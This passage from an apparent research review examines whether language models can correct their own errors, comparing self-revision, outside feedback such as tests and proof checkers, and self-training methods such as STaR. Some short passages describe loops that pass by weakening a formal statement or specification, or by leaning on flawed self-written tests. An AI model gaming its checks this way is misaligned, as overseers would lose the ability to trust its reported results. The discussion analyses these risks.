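Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by giving models the same question with the same error, worded identically, in one of two places. The error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own response, where Tsui inserted it and let the model continue writing.

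Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 21 when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-source models tested without extended reasoning. The test material ranged from trivial sums to real mistakes in competition-level maths. Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had 41.4%.

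Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. This suggests that the models could often correct the error but didn't do so without a prompt. But every case in the test contained an error, so the test couldn't show whether the added word would also make models change correct answers. Ordinary use includes correct answers, and Zhang found that stronger prompting for a different answer increased corruptions more than corrections.

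The blind spot also explains fewer natural mistakes than the headline figure suggests. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, which they clearly had the knowledge to correct. They still missed the rest, perhaps because they didn't know enough to correct them.

Authorship may not be the cause of the effect. A user's message ends before the model starts to write, whereas an error in the model's own response comes in the middle of its turn. Tsui points out that the experiment can't separate authorship from position, and so attributes the blind spot to "conversational role". A model that would continue past a mistake mid-sentence might still catch it when asked for a fresh review.

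### Ten rounds with nothing new

A model that misses an error on its first review might still find it on the fifth or tenth. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 ten-round sequences with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences had one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a factual check, and the rest had none.

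Without a check, the models changed their text less and less. A measure of the difference between successive versions fell from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were not getting closer to the right answers. A check at round three made revisions 28% larger immediately afterwards on the same measure, but this does not show that the revisions were better.

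DeVilling explains the result as a structural limit, arguing that a system that receives no new evidence cannot reduce its uncertainty. This seems too strong, because in mathematics and logic more computation can correct a belief without new evidence. A model that has written 17 × 24 = 398 can find the mistake by working out 20 × 24 = 480 and subtracting 3 × 24 = 72 to get 408. The argument is much more convincing for the treaty date, which a model cannot work out by thinking longer.

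The set-up may also have contributed to the effect. The prompts told the models to improve or correct their last answer *without adding new information*, which discourages new working that might reveal an error. The models were also small, fast ones from 2024. The experiment is good evidence that text can stabilise while accuracy does not, but weak evidence about the best a current model could do in ten rounds.

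### Repaired formatting that counts as a correction

A rise in a model's score may not mean that the model corrected anything. To grade thousands of answers, researchers use a program that looks for the final answer in the model's text and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. A model might correctly work out that 17 × 24 = 408 but reach its length limit before writing the final line. If it writes "408" in the right place on the second attempt, the researchers record a correction, even though the arithmetic was right the first time.

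*The Calibration Floor* measured how often this happens in 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. It separates the change in accuracy on questions where the program could read both the first and the revised answer from the change caused by answers becoming readable or unreadable. When Qwen3.5-9B revised its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score rose by 14.5 points, but only 0.7 of those points came from changes between two readable answers.

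Truncated answers can also make revision look harmful. Under an early set of prompts, many revised answers hit the length limit, and Qwen3.5-2B appeared to lose 21.3 points on GSM8K by revising. With clearer prompts and a higher limit, the loss was 1.7 points.

A revision that makes an answer readable may also change the answer, so the researchers ran a further test. They kept the reasoning the models had written before and after revision, and forced the models to end each piece with an answer in a readable format. Across the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect on readable answers. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining gain may be real, or it may come from asking the model for an answer once more.

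Among readable answers, the larger models in the main experiment rarely changed their answers on most tasks, while the two smallest did so more often and usually for the worse. In an exploratory test, two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, appeared to gain 8 to 27.5 points, but there was no net change among readable answers. But 22% to 49% of first answers in that test were unreadable, and leaving them out probably removes many of the hardest questions, which tend to need the longest working.

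Correction and corruption rates describe a model's reasoning only if the grader can read the answers, which casts doubt on both large losses and large gains in earlier results. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, one revision method took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero on the Game of 24. A change in how the model presented its answers seems a likelier cause than the loss of all its arithmetic ability in one revision. The 25.5-point gain that Zhang recorded for Llama-3.1-8B, from a first score of 17%, should also be checked for a change in presentation.

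### Revision or a better attempt

Wan and colleagues tested Self-Refine's method on four models and five tasks: the Game of 24, word sorting, one-move chess problems and two years of AIME, a maths competition. One round of revision raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 34% to 36%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 30% to 25%, o3-mini's from 73% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop was on the Game of 24, from 84.7% to 52.0%. On that task it corrected about a third of its wrong answers but spoiled about 45% of its right ones, and because most of its first answers were right, it lost far more correct answers than it gained.

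In Self-Thought, the paper's own method, the model writes a general description of the problem instead of a critique. The description covers the problem's variables, its constraints and the kind of solution it needs, and the model uses it to solve the problem again. This raised all four averages, to 54%, 51%, 78% and 72% respectively. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini went from 38.8% to 87.8%.

These impressive gains came without outside feedback, and they show that the choice of procedure can matter a great deal. But finding mistakes may have contributed little to them. The model might do just as well if it wrote the description before its first attempt. If so, the method is a better way to solve problems, and the first answer is unnecessary.

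A common alternative to revision is to sample several answers independently and take the most frequent one. According to Wan and colleagues, Huang's team found that this can outperform prompted self-correction when both methods generate the same number of responses.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with majority voting. Its system samples eight answers and revises each one over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites its reasoning, criticises the result and corrects it. The system then takes a majority vote. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method scored 81.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 79.0% for a vote over eight unrevised answers. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for the unrevised vote.

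Both methods start with eight answers in this comparison, but each refined answer takes 13 calls to the model, so refinement makes 104 calls while simple voting makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the methods on an equal budget. They do have reason to expect diminishing returns from more sampling, since on AIME 2024 problems the number of distinct lines of reasoning rose only from about 1.2 among two samples to 2.5 among 32. Whether a vote over 100 samples would close the gap remains untested.

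The critique contributed only a small part of the largest gain. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 52.2% for the instruction-tuned version of that model, using a majority vote and no revision. Much of the 28.6-point improvement may therefore have come from getting an untuned model to finish its working and state an answer properly.

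Further rounds did not reliably help either. On AMC, another maths competition, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% after two, three, four and five rounds, while Ministral-8B did best after two. Each AMC problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so some of this variation is noise.

### Tasks and training that favour unaided revision

Unaided revision is most likely to work when a model can check an answer using a different method from the one that produced it. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an analysis in which revisiting explicit, checkable constraints still helped somewhat, while revisiting open-ended reasoning did not. For example, a model that has to include ten given words in a paragraph can check for them one at a time. But DeepSeek-R1's collapse on the Game of 24 suggests that a checkable task is not enough. The prompt also has to get the model to perform the check, and the model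 has to keep an answer that passes.

Revision also brings some small gains on tasks that are harder to check. In *The Calibration Floor*, it improved readable answers to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, by 3.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter version. So a second attempt can sometimes retrieve a fact that the first missed, though not one the model never learned. Revision also makes sense when the goal is smoother or more appealing text and small changes in meaning do no harm.

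Training can make a larger difference than prompting. Tsui found that common training sets for ordinary chat models contained almost no examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at recovering from errors in maths, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, although Qwen3 models had one with their reasoning mode switched off.

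Yuxin Chen and colleagues trained models only to judge whether their own answers were right. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 17,000 maths problems. The model solved each problem several times, a program compared its answers with the answer key, and the model earned a reward only for predicting the program's verdict.

Even so, these models solved problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them. Their average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest also used about a quarter as much text. When the researchers planted mistakes in partly finished solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained in self-verification recovered more often than the one trained to solve problems.

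The advantage of self-verification training over problem-solving training in judging solutions shrank as the models grew. Self-verification training raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while problem-solving training barely changed it. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%. Alternating between them produced the best solver at that size, with an average of 40.3%. The experiments covered only maths and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

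A model trained this way can check its work without feedback during use, but it learned to do so from an answer key. The researchers also trained it only on problems it had solved in at least one attempt. To teach the same skill for legal advice or literary translation, developers would first need a dependable way to label answers as right or wrong.

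## What outside feedback adds

An answer key, a test suite or a knowledgeable reviewer can help during revision as well as in training. Such feedback can lower the corruption rate by marking outputs that are already right, so that the model leaves them alone. It can also raise the correction rate by showing what is wrong with the others.

The reviser in the earlier example started with 700 right answers out of 1,000 and reached 755 after one round. If a reliable checker had limited it to revising the 300 wrong answers, it would have reached 790. If the checker's comments had also doubled the correction rate from 30% to 60%, it would have reached 880.

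In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models repeatedly look for bugs in programs and fix them without any test results. The programs were 40 submissions to each of 20 programming-contest problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one bug at a time, each round broke 29.3% of the working programs and repaired 6.2% of the broken ones. If those rates stayed constant, only about 17% of the programs would work in the long run. In some runs, the model ended up alternating endlessly between a working program and a broken one. When the same model instead rewrote whole files and started from broken programs, its repair rate was higher than its breakage rate, at 10.1% against 7.3%.

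The same researchers found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B that tracks whether the model treats code as buggy. When they pushed the activations away from that direction, the model stopped editing, so it no longer corrupted correct programs or repaired broken ones. Making a model more reluctant to edit lowers both the corruption rate and the repair rate. A test result can lower the corruption rate alone, because the result depends on what the program does.

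### A ranking of evaluators

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators in four levels, with the most reliable at the top.

| Evaluator | Basis of the verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and type systems | Fixed logical rules | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | What happens when the program runs | Faults on inputs that no test covers |
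| Judge models and learned reward models | Patterns learned from examples | Errors beyond the judge's competence, and answers that merely appeal to it |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | The model that produced the answer | Mistakes that the model makes confidently every time |

Evaluators lower in the ranking can handle a wider range of tasks. For example, a judge model can grade a poem, but a proof checker can't. Chen, Wang and Qu report that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator ranks highest, but they call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Their caution is justified because the tasks differ along with the evaluators. Maths and programming problems are usually stated precisely, so loops might do better on them even with a mediocre evaluator. The levels also overlap in practice, since a judge model that knows the subject may catch a fault that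 three carelessly written tests miss.

Gaps in a test suite matter more when a loop keeps trying until something passes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, one in six accepted programs will be wrong, however many rounds the loop runs. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are still wrong but pass, two in three will be wrong. İşcan (2026) recorded something similar in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, with very small models on tasks they had already failed eight times. Fresh attempts produced a program that passed the visible tests in 42 cases, but a program also passed the hidden tests in only 26 of these.

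### Program repair at ICML 2026

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tracked how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly revised programs in response to feedback, using four sets of programming problems in Python and Java. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that would eventually recover were already 46 points ahead of those that never did.

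The model wrote several first programs for each problem. A failing program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if at least one other first program for the same problem had passed. Repair therefore worked mainly on problems that the model could also solve by starting again, and feedback seldom led to a solution when every first program had failed. This is partly because a problem too hard for every first attempt is likely to be too hard for a repair as well.

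When a program never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of cases. The figure was about 49% when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts and feedback. Including the full history did not improve the recovery rate overall, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on APPS-Comp, a set of competition problems. This may be because a prompt full of wrong programs makes the model more likely to write another like them.

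How much feedback helps also depends on the kind of error. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) found that models often resolved syntax and runtime errors quickly, but logic errors persisted. An error message about a missing bracket usually identifies the line, whereas a failed test gives an input and a wrong result, from which the model has to work back to the cause. The study's reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds, while the others levelled off early.

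### Feedback or just another attempt

To measure the value of feedback, researchers have to compare attempts with feedback to the same number of attempts without it. A rising success rate doesn't show that a model used the feedback, because each retry is another chance to succeed. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports that sending back error messages raised pass rates for all seven models tested. But a loop that revises only failing programs would probably raise the pass rate even if the error messages were blank.

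*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 13 open-weight models. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem in maths, programming, linguistics and abstract visual puzzles, and an automatic verifier ended the run at the first right answer. In one condition, the model simply tried again. In another, it wrote feedback for itself first, and in a third, a separate model acted as its teacher. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by the tenth attempt, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

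| Task | Retry only | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| Visual puzzles | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying alone produced roughly half the gain models made with the best teacher. Even the retries relied on outside feedback, because the verifier prevented further revision of any correct answer. The last column probably overstates the benefit of a teacher, because the researchers picked the most successful teacher for each model after seeing the results.

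Gains from feedback depended far more on the model receiving it (the student) than on the model writing it (the teacher). Differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained 1% to 12%. Better problem solvers were not reliably better teachers, and in 29% to 41% of comparable pairs the weaker solver taught better.

Unlike the ICML study, this one found that a longer history helped, at least in Cupiał and colleagues' tests on Gemma 4 models. In programming, the benefit was largest when the teacher was a better solver than the student. A strong teacher may be able to use the history to diagnose a recurring mistake. This could explain why the two studies disagree, but neither isolates the cause.

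İşcan took the feedback itself apart. The experiment used three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 combinations of model and task on which eight earlier samples had all failed. Each model then had four more attempts under each of five conditions:

- With no information about the failure, it solved 26 of the 290.
- With its failing program alone, it solved 8.
- With the failing program and generic advice laid out like test results, it solved 11.
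- With the test results alone, it solved 15.
- With the failing program and the test results, it solved 26.

The generic advice served as a placebo. When the failing program was also shown, real test results did much better than the placebo, so their content probably helped. But they only made up for the harm associated with showing the failing program, and starting afresh worked equally well. In a small second sample, the placebo did better than real test results. Models as small as those tested may also use feedback much less well than current large ones.

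Feedback can also help for reasons unrelated to the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, software classified the error and added a fixed instruction to the prompt, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The scene was then reset and the model wrote a new program. Of 252 initial failures, the model recovered from 85.3% within five retries, compared with 68.3% when it retried without the added instructions.

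The researchers then swapped in instructions meant for a different failure on the same task, and recovery was 86.1%. It was the same with one fixed set of instructions per task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from general advice about the task, although given the uncertainty, matched feedback could still be up to about five points better. In a separate test, a prompt with such advice raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, but that prompt also differed in other ways.

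Unsuitable feedback lowered the model's recovery rate. One task required the arm to grasp a nut by its rim, but the standard feedback was to grasp objects at the centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with that feedback and 97.5% without it.

### When good feedback fails

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models solve nearly everything when feedback is close to ideal, as they should if poor feedback were the only obstacle. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, worked on nine tasks in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was shown the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback, and the tested model tried again, up to ten times.

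Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. On the 2024 AIME maths competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. o4-mini read the attempts at questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended thinking, never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not acting on clear and accurate feedback. Human readers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The AIME figures rest on very few cases, since the competition has only 30 problems.

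Better feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong. But models failed to make full use of even the simplest feedback. Crossing out each rejected option in a four-option question guarantees the right answer by the fourth attempt, yet the models often returned to one or two options already marked wrong. Having them sample 25 answers and discard any already given improved the results but did not close the gap.

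The cause of this "friction" remains unclear. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. The term may also cover more than one problem. In one task, models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar base-16 rules, and none exceeded 20% accuracy. A model may understand a comment on such a calculation and still be unable to act on it. RefineBench's guided condition probably produced such large gains because its feedback was easier to act on, since the model could often just add the missing item.

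A model told only that its answer is wrong must find the reason itself, and it may choose the wrong one. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, gave Qwen3-8B this kind of feedback on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The model had to assign each failure to one of five categories. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, it attributed the failure to the format of its answer, and in 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. The fixed categories may have contributed, since the model did somewhat better when it could write its diagnosis freely.

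### Tests that share the program's mistakes

Most code lacks a complete set of tests, so developers often ask the model to write them. Running these tests shows what the program does, but the expected results come from the same model, so they can be wrong in the same way as the program. For example, a model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may write a calendar function that includes 29 February 1900 and then a test that requires that date, so the program passes despite the mistake.

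*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources of tests in otherwise similar repair loops. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed HumanEval+, a set of basic Python problems with extensive tests, before repair and after two rounds.

| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
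| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

The models wrote ten tests per problem. On these problems, 85% to 90% of the expected results were right, but a single wrong one is enough to make a correct program fail. Across this benchmark and a similar one, only 44% to 59% of the test suites had every expected result right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished at 86.6% when it learned only that its program had failed, but at 79.3% when it also saw the failed test and the expected result. This detail helps the model when the test is right, but gives it a specific wrong result to aim for when the test is wrong.

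On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it used its own tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues attribute the contrast to bias in the self-written tests. Another reason may be that false alarms do less damage when fewer programs start out correct. The break-even ratio is about 8 at 89% accuracy and 0.85 at 46%.

The researchers also tried leaving out the expected results, which the model had made up, and keeping only the feedback from running the program. They showed the model the values of the program's variables at each stage, and the model judged whether these made sense. This gave promising improvements on both basic and harder problems.

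Tests catch more faults when a model writes them before the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose. Writing the tests first prevents the model from copying an error from the code into the tests, but the model may still misread the task description in the same way both times.

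### What a proof checker guarantees

Machine-checked mathematics is the strongest case for outside feedback, because the checker does not rely on the judgment of the model that wrote the proof. The model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step fails, the checker reports where it failed and what remains to be proved at that point, which the model can use to revise the proof.

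Chen, Wang and Qu cite 2026 systems such as LEAP, which has language models write and repair Lean proofs, and KVerus, which does similar work for proofs about Rust programs. They conclude that such systems can repair their work many times with essentially no risk of accepting a wrong improvement. With software tests, every extra attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. A sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof of the given statement, so a proof that passes on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first.

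This guarantee holds only if the checker has no relevant bugs and the proof does not rely on extra assumptions that the model has added. The checker also does not ensure that the loop will succeed. The correction rate may be zero, and repeated failures do not show that a theorem is false.

The largest gap is between the formal statement and the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might mistakenly formalise it as "for every such number n, there are numbers p and q such that, *if* p and q are both prime, they add up to n". This is trivially true, because p can be 4, which isn't prime, and then the condition never applies. A checker will rightly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof is no evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

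The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker can confirm that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

If a loop can change the statement as well as the proof, weakening the statement may be the easiest way to pass. People can prevent this by locking the statement before the loop starts and comparing it with what they meant. This comparison is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof of many pages. People also need to read the definitions the statement uses, because an error in a definition can change the statement's meaning even if its wording looks right.

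## Self-training: new ability or better use of existing ability

Unlike self-refinement, self-training changes the model's weights, so any gain carries over to new tasks. The trained model may solve problems that used to be beyond it, or it may only solve more reliably the problems it could already solve some of the time. Gains could build on one another if each round adds new ability that the next round can use, but the loop will eventually run out of things to improve if each round only makes better use of existing ability.

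### One round of STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced a simple form of self-training for reasoning. (The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner".) They wanted a model to work through a problem before answering it, but most datasets contain only questions and answers, and writing out the reasoning by hand is expensive. So they began with a large set of questions and answers and about ten examples of worked reasoning. One round has four steps:

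1. The model reads the examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program compares the answers with an answer key and discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining reasoning, which means training it further on this small, specialised dataset.
4. The fine-tuned model answers the questions again, and the next round begins.

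The model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, so the loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided.

The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and to 72.5% with them. Training the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning, gave 60.0% accuracy. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%.

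STaR relies on outside feedback, but the answer key covers only the final answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, and its reasoning then enters the training set even if it is bad. Some of the reasoning behind right answers only asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more right answers made the trained models worse because more of those answers came with faulty reasoning.

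### Judging better than answering

Without an answer key, a model has to select its own training data. This can still work if the model judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting advantage the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets a question right in half of its attempts. When it judges those attempts, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it keeps 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so two thirds of the kept answers are right. The gap between the kept answers and all the attempts is about 17 points. If training teaches the model to reproduce the kept answers, it will be right about two thirds of the time.

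More generally, if a share p of the answers is right, and the model accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the accuracy after selection is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). For any p between 0 and 1, this is higher than p whenever a is greater than b, so selection can raise accuracy even if the model is a fairly poor judge. But if p is zero, there are no right answers to select.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. This is probably because, as noted earlier, a model can check a fact only against its own memory. Sudoku is different because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. On 4-by-4 puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. But the smaller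 models had practically no gap, perhaps because they could not reliably do even this easy check.

When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the GSM8K answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Once a model has learned to write mostly answers it approves of, it can no longer use its approval to improve them. Song and colleagues also found that part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format.

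### Sharpening

The simplest way for a model to judge an answer is by the probability it assigns to it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse training that rewards each response with the logarithm of its probability under the original model, while penalising the new model for moving away from the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and π₀(y) is the original probability of response y. The best balance between reward and penalty is then:

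π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This follows from the standard result that, with this kind of penalty, the optimum multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. When the reward is log π₀(y), the multiplier is π₀(y)^(1/β). Since β is positive, the exponent in the formula is above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones.

With β = 1, the exponent is 2. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each square by 0.38 gives the new probabilities. A second round squares these new probabilities and divides by their sum in the same way.

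| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one round | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if A is right and falls from 30% to 11% if B is right. The calculation is the same in both cases because the reward depends only on how likely the model already was to give each answer. Extra sampling also becomes less useful if B is right. Ten tries include B at least once 97% of the time with the original model, but only 70% of the time after two rounds.

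Sharpening therefore raises accuracy only if the model's most probable answers are right often enough, a tacit assumption that Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge. To test it, they had seven models write 50 responses to each question in six tasks and kept the response with the highest probability. This often did better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. When they trained some of the models on the selected responses, an improvement remained.

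Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete response, because a likely first word may lead only to unlikely sentences. Finding that response can take an enormous search. Training on the results of such a search lets the model produce them in a single attempt, so the model can become more useful even though it has gained no new information. The search depends on what the model already produces. If the best response has a probability of one in a thousand, sampling methods need about a thousand samples to find it.

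If B is right and a program with an answer key accepts only B, training makes B more likely even though the model prefers A. Developers do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores each answer 1 or 0. Training then favours answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no right answer.

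### Testing for new ability with pass@k

If training only shifts probability toward answers the original model could already produce, the original model should catch up when both models get more tries. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 5% to 0.5%. With one try at each, the average success rate rises from 17.5% to about 45%. With 64 tries at each, the original model averages 98% and the trained model only 64%, because the trained model now rarely produces the correct answer to the second problem.

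*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yue and colleagues that found this crossover in maths, programming and visual tasks. Strozzi calls the outcome "amplification" if gains don't accelerate and the trained model, with its usual number of tries, stays below the level the original can reach with many. The outcome is "compounding" if gains accelerate or the trained model exceeds that level.

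To tell new ability from better use of existing ability, Strozzi used a small programming language for text edits such as turning a full name into initials. Software wrote a random program and ran it on names, dates and similar inputs. A model with 4 billion parameters was given two of the resulting examples and had to write a program that also worked on the others. An interpreter checked the outputs exactly, so no wrong output could count as correct. Strozzi trained the model on its own correct programs for two STaR-style rounds.

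| Model | Easy tasks, 8 tries | Easy tasks, 64 tries | Hard tasks, 8 tries | Hard tasks, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the earlier model with 8 tries but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the earlier model did better with 64 tries every time, on both sets of tasks. Averaged over the four runs, the gain with 8 tries fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard tasks.

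The results fit amplification well, though they come from one small model and two rounds. The "before" model had already had some training on this kind of task, so the comparison is not with an untouched general model. Strozzi adds that the method could not explore beyond the programs the model already found, so the absence of compounding may not carry over to other methods.

Another of Strozzi's findings complicates claims of new ability in general. Some kinds of task had a success rate of zero at first, but those zeros came from groups of only three to five tasks, and larger samples gave success rates of 5% to 38%. A model that starts to succeed at such a task may already have had the ability and failed earlier by chance.

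### Why gains level off

It may seem surprising that gains slow down, since a better model produces more correct answers to learn from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, show that this feedback exists but has a ceiling. They consider a loop in which a model answers n questions per round and trains on its right answers. If p is its current accuracy, then, leaving out a small correction, its accuracy after the next round is with high probability at least:

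1 − γ − K/√(np)

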